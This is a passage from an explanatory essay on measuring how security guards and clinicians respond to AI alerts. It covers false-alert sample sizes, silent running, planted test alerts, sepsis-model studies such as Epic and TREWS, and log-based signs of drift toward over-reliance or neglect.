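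Berger and colleagues also used the recorded answers to simulate having a person and the AI judge each case separately, with a second unaided person deciding when they disagreed. Accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher than when one person received the AI's advice. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases. A hospital might be able to provide one for cancer scans, but a depot probably couldn't for video clips.

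### How many false alerts a test needs

If a team acts on a share *p* of *n* false alerts, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is roughly:

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

For team B, which acts on 15% of false alerts, the margin of error is 16 percentage points with 20 false alerts, 10 points with 50 and 7 points with 100. With 20 alerts of each kind, the plausible ranges for the two teams' d′ overlap. With 100, they run from about 0.3 to 1.3 for team A and from 2.0 to 2.9 for team B. About 50 false alerts per team is a sensible minimum, and 100 is better. Even a team that acts on none of 50 false alerts might still act on up to 6% of them in the long run.

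Responses from the same guard tend to resemble each other, which reduces the information in the sample. If each guard answers *m* false alerts and the correlation between one guard's responses is *r*, the sample is worth about:

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

If ten guards each respond to ten alerts, and responses from the same guard have a correlation of 0.1, the 100 responses provide about as much information as 53 independent ones. Testing more guards therefore helps more than giving each guard more alerts.

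At the quiet depot, it takes about 118 alerts to collect 100 false ones. If 95% of alerts were true, it would take about 2,000. Systems that are usually right give people the most reason to stop checking, but they also take the longest to test using only the errors they make naturally.

### From simulation to live use

A designer can start with a simulation in which guards also answer phones and open gates, because competing work in the chemical-plant experiments stopped people from checking. The events should be as rare as they will be in the job. If the quiet depot's model raises ten alerts an hour, observing responses to 100 false alerts takes about 12 hours of guards' time, and observing responses to 100 true ones takes about 65. Making half the alerts true would shorten the test, but the tester would then learn how guards behave when true alerts are more common than they will be in the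 job. It is better to spread the hours over many guards and accept a less precise figure for true alerts.

The next step is *silent running*, in which the model works on live data but nobody on duty sees its alerts. The owner learns how many alerts arrive per shift, whether they come in bursts and what share are true, provided someone also examines a sample of clips that raised no alert. Silent running can't show how guards will respond, but if it shows that the simulation assumed the wrong rates, the tester should repeat the simulation.

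The owner can then switch the alerts on at a few randomly chosen depots or shifts, while the model keeps running silently at the others. The silent ones give a baseline for how often guards send a patrol to the site of a false alert without seeing the alert. Suppose guards send a patrol to 30% of the places with a visible false alert, and to 8% of the places with a hidden one because patrols go there anyway. Seeing the alert then accounts for 22 of the 30 percentage points. Hospitals need such a baseline even more, since doctors would treat many of the flagged patients without any alert.

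Once the alerts are live everywhere, the software should log when each one appeared, which cameras the guard opened and for how long, what the guard did, and whether anyone later reversed that decision by recalling a car or reopening a dismissed alert. Someone who doesn't know how the guard responded should then check whether each alert in a sample was true. The sample has to include dismissed alerts, or it will miss the intruders that guards wrongly dismissed.

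### Planting false alerts

Testers can also insert alerts they know to be false. Anthropic did this in its study of permission prompts, with one false alert per session. This hardly changed the work, but the test needed more than a thousand people, and its results applied only to the group as a whole.

A planted alert should look like one of the model's mistakes. An obvious fake tests only whether guards can spot fakes, so the best source is an archive of real false alerts from silent running. The software must also intercept the response before it takes effect. If Ben presses "send car" on a planted alert, the screen should tell him it was a test, and no car should leave. Any real alert that arrives during the test must go to the front of the queue.

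Planting false alerts changes the behavior being measured. Adding 50 of them to 1,000 alerts, 950 of which are true, lowers the share of true alerts from 95% to about 90%. Guards may start checking more, which is welcome, but the results will then make their usual habits look better than they are. Guards may also respond more slowly to every alert. At 90 seconds per check, 50 planted alerts would take 75 minutes. And a guard who suspects a test will tend to dismiss the alert, even if the burglary is real. Because dismissing a planted alert counts as correct, frequent testing could raise the team's score while making the depot less safe.

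Staff should know beforehand that they will be tested and what the employer will do with the results, but not when the tests will happen. Reporting results by team is fairer and probably more accurate, because people who fear punishment for a wasted patrol will respond to that fear as well as to the alert. The people a response would affect usually haven't consented to the test. No tester should plant a gun alert that could reach armed police, as the cancelled alert at Kenwood did through one message outside the official route. False drug alerts on real patients are equally hard to defend, because even a genuine alert delayed treatment for four patients in the warfarin trial. In such settings, testers have to use simulated cases and the false alerts that occur naturally.

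### Sepsis alerts as a field example

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic patient records, released a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the alert. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis.

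The model's area under the curve was 0.63. This is the chance that it gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. According to Physician's Weekly (2021), it raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients yet missed 67% of those with sepsis. In only 7% of all sepsis cases, the model flagged a patient whom clinicians had not treated in time.

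These figures describe the alert, not how staff respond to it. A later commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. That figure leaves out nurses who read an alert and walk to the bedside without clicking, so it doesn't show that staff ignored the rest. The commentary adds that the model's accuracy figure fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. If an alert mostly follows a doctor's suspicion, staff will often agree with it even when it hasn't influenced them.

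### Why promptly confirmed patients may differ

TREWS, a machine-learning system from Johns Hopkins University, asks a clinician to confirm each sepsis alert. Adams and colleagues published the best-known study of it in 2022. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* that the system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The main comparison covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for recorded differences, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others.

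However, nobody assigned patients to have their alerts confirmed promptly. Clinicians may confirm quickly when the diagnosis is clear, the ward has enough staff or the illness is progressing in a familiar way, and each of these could affect survival on its own. A hypothetical example shows how large a survival gap such differences can produce. Suppose 600 patients have clear symptoms and a 12% risk of death, while 400 have several illnesses at once and a 24% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the clear cases and 40% of the complicated ones.

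| | Confirmed promptly | Not confirmed promptly |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 480 | 120 |
| Complicated cases | 160 | 240 |
| Expected deaths | 96 | 72 |
| Death rate | 15% | 20% |

Prompt confirmation has no effect in this example, yet patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly have a death rate five points lower. Adjustment can remove the part of such a gap due to recorded facts, such as age or blood pressure, but not the part due to a doctor's sense that the case is straightforward. The comparison could also understate the benefit if clinicians confirm fastest for the patients who look sickest. Taj and colleagues rated the study at serious risk of bias for these reasons.

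The FDA cleared the commercial version on 30 April, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), and news reports of the clearance dropped the distinction. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* stayed close to the study, reporting that patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on alerts. HealthDay wrote in *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) that the tool "has reduced deaths by nearly 20%".

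The study is also limited as a test of trigger use because every patient in the main comparison had sepsis, so every alert was true. It might show that prompt attention to true alerts helps, but it can't show whether clinicians treated false alerts differently.

### The newest sepsis evaluations

For the clearance, the company tested the device on 7,732 hospital visits. According to Innolitics's summary of the FDA's data, the device agreed with the reference diagnosis in 79.4% of visits with sepsis and 89.5% of those without. The test plan required the lower end of the margin of error to exceed 80% for both figures, but for visits with sepsis it was 74.2%. The width of that margin suggests there were about 230 sepsis cases, which would mean that about one in five flagged visits involved sepsis.

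Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tracked its performance across 227,091 visits to four US health systems. The new version outperformed the old one at every site, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis. If each high score counted as a separate alert, and only sepsis within the next 12 hours counted as a case, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every case.

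The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, although every site had tuned the model to its own patients. An Epic spokesperson told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that the current model has built-in features to handle such differences. The range suggests that a hospital still can't use another's threshold.

Live use also makes it harder to tell true alerts from false ones. The validation counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient showed signs of organ failure and clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore count as true because of the doctor's response, and an alert that everyone ignores may count as false because nobody treated the patient. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The distortion may be small, since they found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch and all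 four systems had already been using the old alert. They would have preferred to run both models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

A test of trigger use is distorted when false alerts that clinicians acted on are recorded as true, or true alerts they ignored are recorded as false, because both errors make clinicians seem more discerning than they are. Suppose clinicians act on 50 of 100 true alerts and 50 of 100 false ones, so their d′ is zero. If there are ten errors of each kind, the records show them acting on 60% of true alerts and 40% of false ones, which gives an apparent d′ of 0.5. Reviewers who judge the cases without seeing the alert or the treatment would remove much of this error, but the reviews would take many hours.

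Trials offer firmer evidence that sepsis alerts speed up care. Taj and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in which a flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In a Thai trial with 574 patients, an alert on a shared display raised the share treated within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. Sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points after COMPOSER, a system that alerts nurses, was introduced, but that study compared periods before and after the change and had no concurrent control group. Antibiotics came sooner only after alerts that nurses had marked for immediate referral to a doctor, which again raises the problem of who gets prompt attention.

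All of these studies also analysed patients who had sepsis. Hospitals want faster treatment of true cases, but this would also happen if staff gave antibiotics to everyone the model flagged. A trial could settle whether staff do this by showing the alert for half of the flagged patients, hiding it for the rest, and also counting how many patients without sepsis received antibiotics in each group.

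### What each kind of study can show

| Evidence | Strength | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Student laboratory samples | Researchers control which alerts are true, so they can measure how one design change affects responses to both kinds | Students have little skill in the task and nothing at stake, so the size of an effect may not carry over |
| Simulators with trained staff | Professionals can face dangerous false alerts without harm | Groups are small, people know it is a test, and emergencies come too often |
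| Logs from live use | Thousands of ordinary responses, with times, checks and reversals | No record of a glance out of the window or of anyone's reasons, and often no reliable label for which alerts were true |
| Incident reports | The full chain of events, including routes that nobody thought to test | No rates, because a false alert that someone quietly dismissed produces no report |

Interviews can supply reasons that logs lack. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians who used TREWS at a 285-bed hospital. But people's accounts may not match their actions. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a fire message later judged that message insufficient evidence. If interviewed before the flight, they would probably have shown a sound understanding of the alert.

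The different kinds of evidence are most useful when researchers use one to decide what to examine with another. The Kenwood incident could not show how often principals call the police after a cancellation, but a district can try the same sequence of events in a drill. If logs show guards sending cars within three seconds, a simulation can establish whether they would also do so when a fox set off the alert.

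### Signs of drift

People's habits can change after a system passes its tests, as may have happened with the warfarin alert. Reviewing the logs monthly can catch such changes, though each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Measure | Towards trigger use | Towards neglect | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before responding | Staff act sooner than a check could take | Staff respond late or not at all | Practice, or a busier shift |
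| Evidence opened | Fewer checks before acting | Fewer checks before dismissing | Staff can see the answer elsewhere |
| Known false alerts | Staff act on more of them | Staff act on few, along with few true ones | The false alerts have become harder or easier to recognise |
| Reversals | More cars recalled on the way | More dismissed alerts reopened after a loss | Supervisors have started reviewing more cases |
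| Written reasons | The same phrase for every action | The same phrase for every dismissal | The form offers only a few choices |
| Alert settings | Staff ask for automatic action | Staff mute alerts or close them in batches | The alerts really are that good or that bad |

Small changes in these measures are weak evidence that guards are treating alerts differently. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 30% in the share of false alerts that guards act on, the owner needs about 120 false alerts from before the change and another 120 from after it. The two sets should also be similar in difficulty, since a new camera or a change in the night crews' hours can alter the alerts even if guards treat them the same way.

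Suppose Ben's typical response time falls from 20 seconds to four. Opening the second camera takes eight seconds, so he must usually be skipping it. If he still sends a car to only about 15% of false alerts, he has probably learned to judge alerts from the first picture. If that share has risen towards team A's 80%, he has stopped checking the pictures before sending a car.
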